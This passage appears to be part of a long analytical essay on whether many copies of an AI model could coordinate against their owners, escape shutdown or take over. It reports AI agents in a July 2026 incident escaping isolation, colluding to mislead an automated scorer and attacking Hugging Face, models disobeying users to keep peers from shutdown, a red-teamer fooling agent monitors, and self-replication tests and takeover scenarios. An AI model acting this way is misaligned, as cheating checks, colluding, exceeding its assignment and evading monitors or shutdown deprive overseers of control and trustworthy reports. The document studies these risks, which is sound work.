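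Splitting up information can reduce performance even more than splitting up tasks. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent that receives all the information with groups whose members each receive part of it and have to pool what they know. The success rate for groups of two was 15 to 49 per cent lower than the single agent's. For groups of 50, it was 80 to 100 per cent lower on the harder problems. Copies can often avoid this loss by reading the same files, but not when the material is too long for any one of them to take in.

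Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Among *n* workers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate, which comes to 45 for a team of ten and about 500 billion for a million copies. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the software, so this result does not show that eight is the best team size.

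A larger team can also produce more in total while wasting more of its effort. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that when a group doubled from 10 agents to 20, most models completed more tasks, but the efficiency of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent.

### A hundred agents, and a thousand

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of organising 100 agents on 12 tasks, including writing fast code for AI chips and putting mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best result. On 10 of the 12 tasks, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone. The teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that large. On each of those tasks, a single team of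 100 did worse than a single team of 64.

A simple formula explains why working alone falls short. If the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* attempts will on average score about

*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

Because this formula grows with the square root of a logarithm, going from 100 attempts to a million raises the best result only from about 3.0 to about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. Working together raises the mean itself. On the hardest mathematical task, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best team of ten scored 54.8.

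The same study offers some support for Karnofsky's view that numbers can make up for a lack of genius. Wang and colleagues compared five agents running GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model, with several teams of the small model used in most of their tests, at the same total price. The small model's teams won on four of the eight tasks compared. On one of the study's 12 tasks, exploiting a flaw in a web browser, separate teams also outscored lone agents. The researchers warn that safety tests on single agents may understate what teams can do.

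Their largest teams may have suffered from poor design as well as from their size. With 64 or 100 members, the team's message board listed only the newest and unread posts. Each large team size was also tested in only one to five runs. A different design kept improving well beyond that point. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked groups of agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. The groups had no manager. Each agent claimed a piece of work, did it, tested it and merged it into the shared program. It also posted its findings and failures to a common record, which the system passed on to the others.

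Across five very difficult programs, one agent passed an average of 19.3 per cent of the tests, 32 agents passed 26.5 per cent and 128 agents passed 28.8 per cent. For pandoc, a document converter, the score rose from 33.9 per cent with one agent to 50.9 per cent with 128 and 55.1 per cent with 1,024, so the last eightfold increase in agents added about four points. Every group had six hours, so the largest had about a thousand times as many agent-hours as the single agent.

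The larger groups also made progress sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the half-hour check. Eight agents took an hour and a half to reach that level, and the single agent had not reached it after two hours.

Time was also the main gain in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to work as a small company with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. When a single agent could write as many tokens as the whole company, the two scored about the same on average, but the company needed only about a third of the time by the researchers' calculation. If Amdahl's law alone determined the speedup, a threefold gain from nine agents would mean that a quarter of the job could not be divided among them, and that adding more agents could never make the company more than four times as fast as a single agent. Still, reaching the same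 plan in a third of the time could be a large advantage in a conflict.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The biggest team of agents so far worked on mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI used an internal model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or roughly 270 each if all of them came from that group. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

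OpenAI's researchers organised some of this work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question and encouraged them to try different approaches. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They later used OpenAI's Codex software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. According to Scientific American, the agents used an approach developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

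Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent running for 100 years. Zarov and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't prove that so many were needed. But it does show that a very large group of agents can work productively on one hard problem when people divide the work and combine the results. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof within hours, which isn't possible for a new missile.

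### What identical copies share

The copies' shared blind spots also matter in research. Trammell suggests that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. Sharing results can make the problem worse. In one run that Wang and colleagues studied, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team but draws a large one towards a single answer.

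Owners can preserve different approaches by keeping teams apart, which is partly why ten teams of ten did so well. OpenAI's instructions to its groups had a similar purpose. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents working to improve a language model's training formed three teams, each with its own part of the problem, and found seven improvements of quite different kinds. Trammell expects that further training could eventually make copies more varied than a human team of the same size. However, copies with different weights are more expensive to run.

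Despite these weaknesses, copies have an advantage that no human organisation has. A new copy can start with the same context as an experienced one, and read the same code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. A developer can also train the model further on what some copies have learned, then give the new weights to all of them. OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model during the Navier–Stokes effort.

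Written notes spread faster than new weights, but the copies have to read them. If each of a million copies posted one 50-word finding a day, every copy would have 50 million words to read daily, the length of about 500 novels. Large groups therefore need a way to filter and summarise. In an Anthropic test that Zarov and colleagues describe, 100 agents given only messaging tools sorted themselves into two tiers, with about a dozen leading the rest.

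Having one agent do all the coordinating can make a team perform worse. When Wang and colleagues put a manager in charge and stopped the workers from talking to each other, on three of the tasks the teams did worse than agents working alone, because everybody had to wait for the manager. Teams with a manager did best on Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, so the right structure seems to depend on the job. An army of copies would have to do many different jobs at once, and no experiment has yet tested a large group on such varied work.

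## Whether copies would act together

The teams in those experiments worked together because somebody had told them to. Copies that rebelled against their owners would need a shared purpose that nobody had assigned, and they would have to keep to it even when obeying their owners was safer.

### Why copies might be loyal to one another

Human armies have trouble acting together. In 1917, after a failed offensive, soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused orders to attack. Soldiers have families and lives of their own to lose, and generals sometimes want to replace the president. Governments therefore spend a good deal on pay, drill, propaganda and military police.

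Copies of one model have no families, and none would try to take another's job unless training had produced that ambition. They also start with the same dispositions, so if training has made the model tend to deceive people in a certain situation, every copy will tend to do the same.

A copy can get a fair idea of what another copy would do by considering what it would do itself. Human plotters have to find out who sympathises with them, and each approach risks exposure. Suppose 1,000 people know of a plot and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about 0.004 per cent. If 1,000 copies instead all make the same decision, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they decide to report, the plot has a 99 per cent chance of staying secret. Real copies would fall somewhere between these cases, because their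 circumstances differ.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

Exact copies may even be able to cooperate without communicating. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who care only about their own scores choose separately whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This copy cooperates** | 3 for each | 0 for this copy, 5 for the other |
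| **This copy defects** | 5 for this copy, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In the twin version of the prisoner's dilemma, the other player is an exact copy with the same information. Both run the same calculation and must reach the same answer, so either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. A copy that understands this has a reason to cooperate.

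The argument can hold even if the copies don't always make the same choice. Let *p* be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating has an expected score of 3*p*, and defecting has one of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. But if both cooperate with the same probability *c* and draw their answers independently, each has an expected score of 1 + 3*c* − *c*², which is highest when both always cooperate.

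Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice will cause, so a copy should defect because its choice can't change the other copy's. Under evidential decision theory, a player should also consider what its choice reveals about the other player, and should cooperate if the two are similar enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, which treats the choice as the output of a procedure that both copies are running. Under this theory, a player should choose the best output for that procedure, which means cooperating with an exact twin. Douglas Hofstadter had reached much the same conclusion in the 1980s and called it "superrationality".

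The dilemma arises only because each copy cares about its own score. If both want the highest combined score, cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other copy cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects, so all three decision theories recommend it. Whether copies share a goal therefore matters more than which decision theory they follow.

A revolt also differs from a prisoner's dilemma because joining is worthwhile only if enough others join. It is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In the version that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses to test models, two players who both choose the stag get 4 each, and two who both choose the hare get 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Choosing the stag has the higher expected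 payoff for a player who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will choose it too. A riskier version raises this threshold to three-quarters. This reasoning holds even under causal decision theory, so copies could join a revolt without any special theory about twins if they were confident enough that the others would join. Copies of one model have better grounds for such confidence than models from different developers and generations, which the study found to differ in how much they cooperate.

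### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is the most thorough early account of a united population of copies. It discusses emulations, the scanned human brains that Hanson also wrote about, and defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general and compared such groups to social insects.

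Accepting deletion would make the group much more productive. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. A group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers, and delete the rest. A self-interested emulation would try to escape such treatment.

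The same method could produce reliable loyalty. Before copying a saved emulation, its owners could question it, put it through staged situations and inspect its software. Its copies would begin with the motives that passed these tests. Experience might later change those motives, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman wrote that a ruler could staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force" this way, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents.

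Some people might accept the deletion of a copy because they think survival is a matter of psychological continuity, so that losing one copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Shulman expected competition to favour groups whose members were willing to be deleted. If emulations earned barely enough to pay for their hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let these groups outbid the others.

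His military example involves two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for a society of self-interested individuals. A superorganism could replace its lost members as soon as it had built new hardware, so it might regard the losses as ordinary turnover. The threat of retaliation would then deter it much less.

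Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, described Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. His own book, *The Age of Em*, describes copies that grow apart as their experiences differ.

Language models are already run under something like Shulman's regime, although nobody asks for their consent. Companies constantly end sessions and start new ones from the same weights. This helps an owner who wants obedient copies, because a copy that drifts from its instructions soon disappears. It also makes rebellion harder, because ending a session erases any plan not recorded elsewhere. Market pressure also differs from that in Shulman's regime, because customers choose models that do what customers want, which is a different trait from willingness to die for other copies.

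### Same weights, different goals

Two copies can easily end up working for opposing sides, because their common origin does not determine whose interests each one serves. One might negotiate for a buyer and the other for the seller, each with its own documents and memory of earlier dealings.

Even identically worded goals can conflict. If each copy wants "my task" to succeed, the copies want different things, like two runners who both want to win. A goal such as "keep this model in use" would unite them, because it refers to the same thing for every copy. It is unclear what "I" covers when an AI's goal contains that word. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, raises this problem for tests of whether an AI resists shutdown. Researchers have to decide whether the agent is the model, one instance, one conversation or something else before they can tell what counts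 as shutting it down. The paper suggests putting AI agents inside a company-like legal body in which they have a say. An agent might then regard that body's survival as its own, and not mind when a single instance ends. If that worked, it would also give many copies a common interest, which could help or hurt depending on the body's goals.

### What language models do when they meet themselves

Researchers have begun to test how models treat their own kind, with mixed results. Even the evidence on whether models can recognise themselves is inconsistent. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) reviews one study in which models could distinguish their own writing from that of other models and people, and another in which models asked to pick out their own answers seemed to choose the best one instead.

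Long and Teplica avoided the problem by telling models whom they were playing. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point they contributed, but if both contributed everything, they got 16 points each instead of 10. The game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters sometimes told a model that it was playing "another AI agent" and sometimes that it was playing itself, although its opponent was a different model.

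If models reasoned as the twin argument recommends, they would contribute more when they believed they were playing themselves. Three of the four models did so when told to be selfish, but when told to value the common good, they contributed less if they believed they were playing themselves. The largest difference was about 4 points out of 10. When the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less when playing a supposed copy, whatever their instructions.

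Another version of the game used four real copies of the same model. Copies of Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more when they knew the others were copies. Selfish copies of Qwen3 also contributed more, selfish copies of Llama 4 contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no clear difference. These are 2025 models in a game with nothing at stake, but the results don't support the idea that copies reliably favour one another.

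Better reasoning may not make copies more cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models such as GPT-4o with models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds.

Copies can nevertheless help one another without feeling kinship, because they think alike. In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) gave between 2 and 128 copies of a model the same four-question quiz. Each copy's notes contained two of the answers. The copies could write on a shared wiki, but the rules forbade sharing answers, and nobody told them that the other players were copies. The wiki had no search or list of pages, so a copy could find another's answer only by guessing the page's exact title.

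Tan and colleagues counted how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it. Across five models, the average rate rose from 17 per cent with 2 copies to 39 per cent with 16 and 56 per cent with 128. Most of the early rise occurred because larger groups had more copies that could post the answer. If each of *h* copies that know an answer has a chance *π* of posting it under the title another copy looks up, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − (1 − *π*)^*h*. The researchers could use behaviour measured in pairs to predict the rate for groups of up to 16 copies to within about 2 percentage points. In larger groups, most models broke the rule more often than predicted, partly because copies followed the example of others. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 posted an answer 38 per cent of the time after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, and 68 per cent after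 reading one with 32 to 63.

The choice of model affected the rate at least as much as the number of copies did. With 128 copies, the rate was 93 per cent for Gemma 3 and 13 per cent for the largest Qwen3 model tested. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule, though they shared answers freely once the researchers removed it. More capable models were not more likely to break the rule.

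### The July 2026 incident

A much larger case happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were mostly or entirely GPT-5.6 Sol.

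Each agent had its own task, so by the argument about "my task" they had little reason to help one another. But many had exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed, which gave them a common interest in finding a way to cheat. Much of what they did together was meant to mislead the automated scorer they expected to check their work. Some also helped against their own interests, risking failure on their own tasks in experiments that could benefit only the others. A few looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

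A chain of command also appeared. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10 per cent of all those on the message board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to that agent. Of 533 agents already using the board, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack, although their reasoning showed they recognised it as unethical and outside their assignment.

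However, the agents were far from united. They ignored requests to wait and overwrote one another's work. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to post the keys needed for signing messages, so that others could check who had written each message. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the danger to its task too great.

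Training may explain some of the cooperation. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and warns that these readers may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were. Even so, the incident is the best evidence so far that copies with separate tasks can form a large organisation without any person asking them to. These agents worked together to pass a test, and it is unknown whether copies would stay together for an aim as distant as ruling people.

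Models may also protect one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed their users to keep another model from being shut down. The rate reached as high as 99 per cent when the other model had been cooperative. The researchers' possible explanations, quoted in Fortune (2026), include patterns learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm other agents, and "something resembling AI solidarity". The higher rates for cooperative models suggest that past interactions matter, so shared weights cannot be the whole explanation.

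### One fault in every copy

A correlated failure occurs when many copies make the same mistake or choice at once because they share weights. A person who wants to turn a human army against its government has to win over many officers separately, but a hidden flaw from training, a bad update or a sufficiently clever piece of text could affect every copy that encounters the same conditions.

Copies are poor monitors of one another because they can share the same blind spots. Suppose a company uses five AI monitors, each with a 1 per cent chance of missing an attack. If their errors are independent, all five will miss the same attack only once in 10 billion attacks. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five could miss one attack in a hundred.

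This uniformity also helps the defenders. They can test a single copy thousands of times, as Shulman imagined owners doing, and learn a lot about the others. An input that makes one copy stop or confess will probably work on many. Defenders can also disable many copies at once by withdrawing the model they run on, an option they wouldn't have against a human conspiracy. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model that had supplied about 95 per cent of the agents.

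Waymo's driverless cars are an everyday example. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. A taxi company with human drivers could have suspended only those at fault. Because Waymo's cars share software, an error by several was a reason to doubt all of them, and the company could take the whole fleet off the freeways with one decision. That was easy because Waymo still controlled every car, whereas a developer would not control copies running on stolen weights.

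### Whether AI systems would keep one another in check

If copies of one model tend to fail together, the obvious safeguard is to have other models watch them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a main proponent of this approach, argues that if somebody built a hostile AI, larger and better-funded groups could build AI systems to defeat it, much as police deal with criminals. He also doubts that AI systems would have any drive to dominate.

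The distribution of computing power gives his argument some support. OpenAI had around 7 per cent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. If every copy running on OpenAI's chips had rebelled, others would still have controlled the remaining 93 per cent. The rebels would have been heavily outnumbered, though they would have had the advantage of surprise.

Karnofsky replies that the comparison changes if AI systems side with one another against people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he compares the situation to a civil war. In his scenario, the systems mostly behave well until they see a chance to win together, so people could not tell from their earlier good behaviour which side they would take. He says little about how systems from rival companies would agree to act together, except that they could open email accounts and write to one another.

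That step is harder than he makes it sound. A company's security staff could read the emails, or pose as a sympathetic AI and ask about the plan. Each system would have to trust strangers whose training and instructions it could not inspect, and a single informer could expose everyone. Any reliable method AI systems found to check one another's intentions would probably also help people check the systems' intentions. But the agents in July trusted messages from strangers with very little proof of identity, and did a lot together before anybody stopped them.

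The experiments suggest that cooperation is weaker between different models. When Tan and colleagues mixed copies of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, all 11 mixed groups broke the rule less often than expected from the average for the two models alone. Two copies of Gemma 3 chose the same page title 64 per cent of the time and two copies of Qwen3 30 per cent, but a mixed pair did so only about 5 per cent of the time. This tested whether models could find one another without communicating, and rival models that could talk freely might do much better. In the July incident, instances of two different models worked together, though both models came from OpenAI.

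Models from rival developers share no weights, but they could develop some of the same faults because their developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. The balance could also fail without every system joining a revolt. A monitor that was reluctant to get another model shut down might not report what it saw, and the findings on peer preservation make this a realistic concern. The attackers may not need complete unity either, since the conquistadors fought among themselves and still won.

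LeCun's argument therefore works best against a revolt by a single model, and Karnofsky's reply works only if many models share the fault or the willingness to rebel. Who is right depends largely on how independent the models' failures are, which developers can influence. Shulman proposed one arrangement for treaties between superorganisms that did not trust each other. Inspection teams would include copies from every side, and each member would have its own way of raising the alarm. Members could send only short public messages, which would leave little room for secret codes. The teams would also return regularly to their saved states, so a country could let them in without fearing that its rivals would use what they had learned to attack it. Companies could use a similar mix of rival models to watch their agents, but it would protect them only while at least one model was willing to report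 the others.

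## Whether people could shut the copies down

The most common objection to an AI army is that people could switch off the servers. Unlike defeated soldiers, who can hide and keep fighting, a copy stops as soon as its chips lose power.

### Why the off switch is a serious safeguard

The best models don't fit on ordinary computers. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, so just to hold them in memory requires seven Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each and cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The leading closed models are probably larger.

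A large population of AI copies would need a very large data center. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, a million copies of Kimi K2.6 with long contexts would occupy the equivalent of roughly 430,000 H100s. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so together they would need about 300 megawatts before cooling, about the average demand of 250,000 American homes. Nobody could run such a site in secret, because it would show up in satellite images and its owner would have to deal with a power company, a chip supplier, builders and local officials. Several of these could cut the site off, and it would also need people to maintain it.

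By the same arithmetic, a thousand copies would need only about 300 kilowatts, about as much as an ordinary office building might use. The concentration of AI in a few large data centres therefore protects people much better against large populations of copies than against small ones.

Stopping one model is also much easier than stopping all AI. When OpenAI withdrew the research model behind most of the agents in the July 2026 incident, all other AI systems kept running. Customers who lose one company's model can usually switch to another's.

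Shutdown could still fail if the copies spread to machines their developer does not control, if hostile systems held a site that people could not or would not attack, or if people depended on the copies too much to stop them.

### Tests of self-replication

An AI system self-replicates when it, rather than a person, sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed in July 2023 that researchers test for this ability. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), METR's framework covers whether an agent can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. One task was to set up GPT-J, a published model, on a rented server. The framework did not require an agent to steal its own weights. Getting the weights may be the hardest step in copying a closed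 model, because the developer guards them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the longest series of results. The institute's RepliBench benchmark divides self-replication into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Its tasks include simplified versions of passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

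The models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. In the real world, a system would have to do all of this in sequence without anybody noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13 per cent of the time, though retries would improve the odds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task. The UK institute still thought the 2025 models were unlikely to succeed outside a test, and it had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

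Pan and colleagues tested whether 32 AI models could copy themselves. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 did so when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". One of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the machine it was copying itself to.

A high success rate can also come from easy tasks. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) grades replication from level 0, copying a file within a folder, to level 5, managing copies across many systems. Eight models attempted five tasks each and passed 26 of the 40 attempts, or 65 per cent. No task went beyond level 2, and none required a model to obtain money or computing power. The test machines had about two gigabytes of memory, so the agents were copying a small program, not the weights of a large model.

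The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests come closer to showing whether AI agents would copy themselves without being asked. In its July 2025 report, agents managed an overloaded service and could start extra copies of themselves to handle the demand. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in these tests, larger models within a family carried a higher risk of uncontrolled copying, but some very capable models stayed within their limits.

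In the laboratory's February 2026 test, an automatic process kept removing the agent's copies, and the agent could escape it only by setting up a separate service that the process would leave alone. Liu and colleagues tested 21 versions of models from 2024 to mid-2025. Two-thirds of the versions started extra copies in at least 60 per cent of their runs, but 14 of the 21 never managed to set up a separate service. The best, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 70 per cent of the time. Some of the others kept adding copies to the service that the process was shrinking. The researchers had told every agent to keep its service available, so an agent that moved was arguably following instructions, which makes the test better evidence of competence than of any wish to survive.

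In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that some models could complete every step of spreading from machine to machine without human help in a controlled experiment. These studies differ too much for their rates to show a single trend, but together they suggest that setting up a copy was becoming a routine technical job by 2026, at least when nobody was trying to stop it.

### The growth condition

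A system that can copy itself once may still fail to spread. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) uses a measure from biology, the average number of offspring that can themselves reproduce. A copy that runs but cannot set up another copy does not count toward this average.

Suppose that each working copy sets up *b* new copies a day, that a fraction *s* of them can do the same, and that a copy lasts *L* days on average before somebody removes it or its money runs out. The average number of lasting successors is

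*R* = *b* × *s* × *L*.

The population can keep growing only if *R* is greater than 1. If a copy takes 20 days to set up each new one, and half of the new ones work, copies have to last more than 40 days on average. If defenders remove them after 30 days, *R* is 0.75, and an outbreak that starts with one copy will produce about four working copies, including the first, before it dies out. If removal takes 60 days, *R* is 1.5, and after 20 generations one copy would have about 3,300 working descendants.

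A small outbreak can die out by chance even when *R* is above 1. Let *q* be the chance that all the descendants of one copy eventually disappear, assuming that working copies appear and disappear at random at constant rates. The original copy disappears before setting up a successor with probability 1/(1 + *R*). Otherwise there are two copies, and both lines have to die out. So

*q* = 1/(1 + *R*) + [*R*/(1 + *R*)] × *q*²,

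and when *R* is above 1 the solution is *q* = 1/*R*. With *R* at 1.5, a single escaped copy has a two-thirds chance of leaving no lasting population. For ten copies that survive or fail independently, the chance falls to less than 2 per cent. It is therefore worth a great deal to catch an outbreak while it consists of one or two copies.

In practice *R* would change as defenders learned and the copies ran out of machines that were easy to reach. Hintze points out that a model copying its own weight file makes a perfect copy, and that a population without variation cannot evolve. The copies would therefore keep their shared weaknesses, although they could still change their behaviour by passing on different notes. Training each successor from scratch would introduce variation, but Hintze found this technically and economically infeasible for a large model at present.

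### Hardware and money

*R* also depends on whether the copies can pay for their chips. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown until they form a self-sustaining population. It warns that by then no single party can shut them down on every machine they use. It recommends that organisations limit the number of agents and their total spending before anything goes wrong.

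If renting an H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour, a server with eight of them would cost about $175,000 a year. Several copies could share it, but they would have trouble earning that much honestly. Legitimate companies sell work by the same or better models, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Rogue copies would have higher costs, because they could not get bulk discounts and would have to spend some of their effort hiding. They would also struggle to train better versions of themselves, so their skills would soon be out of date. Crime might pay better, but it would give police and banks a reason to look for them.

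These limits would probably keep a rogue population small without eliminating it. Chips have many owners in many countries, not every seller checks its customers carefully, and governments have often failed to eradicate criminal networks despite great effort. A few thousand surviving copies would fall far short of an army, but they would be a serious crime problem and would make it harder for governments to enforce a pause in AI development.

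Hintze expects that people could easily detect a current large model spreading covertly because of its size, but that better hardware and algorithms may change this. Small models are the more immediate concern. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI models might be only months away from spreading to household devices such as smart ovens and televisions. Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI models will soon self-replicate on their own* (2026) says this would make them difficult to stop. According to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion weights could replicate in the company's experiments but struggled to complete the entire process. At four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes, while a cheap television box has only a few. Models that fit on such devices would be much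 less capable than the ones people fear, but they could spread without relying on a data centre that people could close.

Copies would have a better chance of starting out on an AI company's own computers, because the weights and chips are already there. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were relatively poor at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an adversary would do.

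A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of an AI model trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But models do much of their hard thinking in writing, where monitors can read it. If the monitors could have read the researcher's notes too, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

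METR's assessment is the best available evidence that people could shut down rogue deployments in early 2026. However, the companies could redact confidential information or withdraw without explanation before METR published anything. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

### Karnofsky's protected sites

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to shut down AI systems would make things harder for hostile ones. If everyone realised what the systems were trying to do, people could shut down or attack the few places that house most of the servers. The systems would therefore need at least one site that was safe from shutdown.

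He thinks a large population of copies would find a way to get a site. They might recruit human allies to own it on paper, so that it looked like an ordinary business. The copies there would earn money, buy hardware and gain more allies. Eventually they might have enough destructive power to make governments hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries.

The plan is weakest before the site is safe. The copies would need weapons or powerful allies to deter an attack, but they would first need a safe place to acquire them. Until then, a bank, a tax inspector or an unhappy ally could expose the scheme. Karnofsky offers several routes and argues that people shouldn't count on blocking all of them. But most of the routes involve this period of exposure, so good detection would make many of them less likely.

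Karnofsky also says that a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population of copies. On 2025 hardware, a million copies would have needed hundreds of megawatts, which would be hard to pass off as the power use of a small trading firm's server room. More efficient chips would reduce this difficulty. He suggests that the copies could also hide on a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. This would solve the power problem, but the company could still shut them down. His scenario is much stronger if the AI systems people rely on for defence join the other side, but that is a large assumption.

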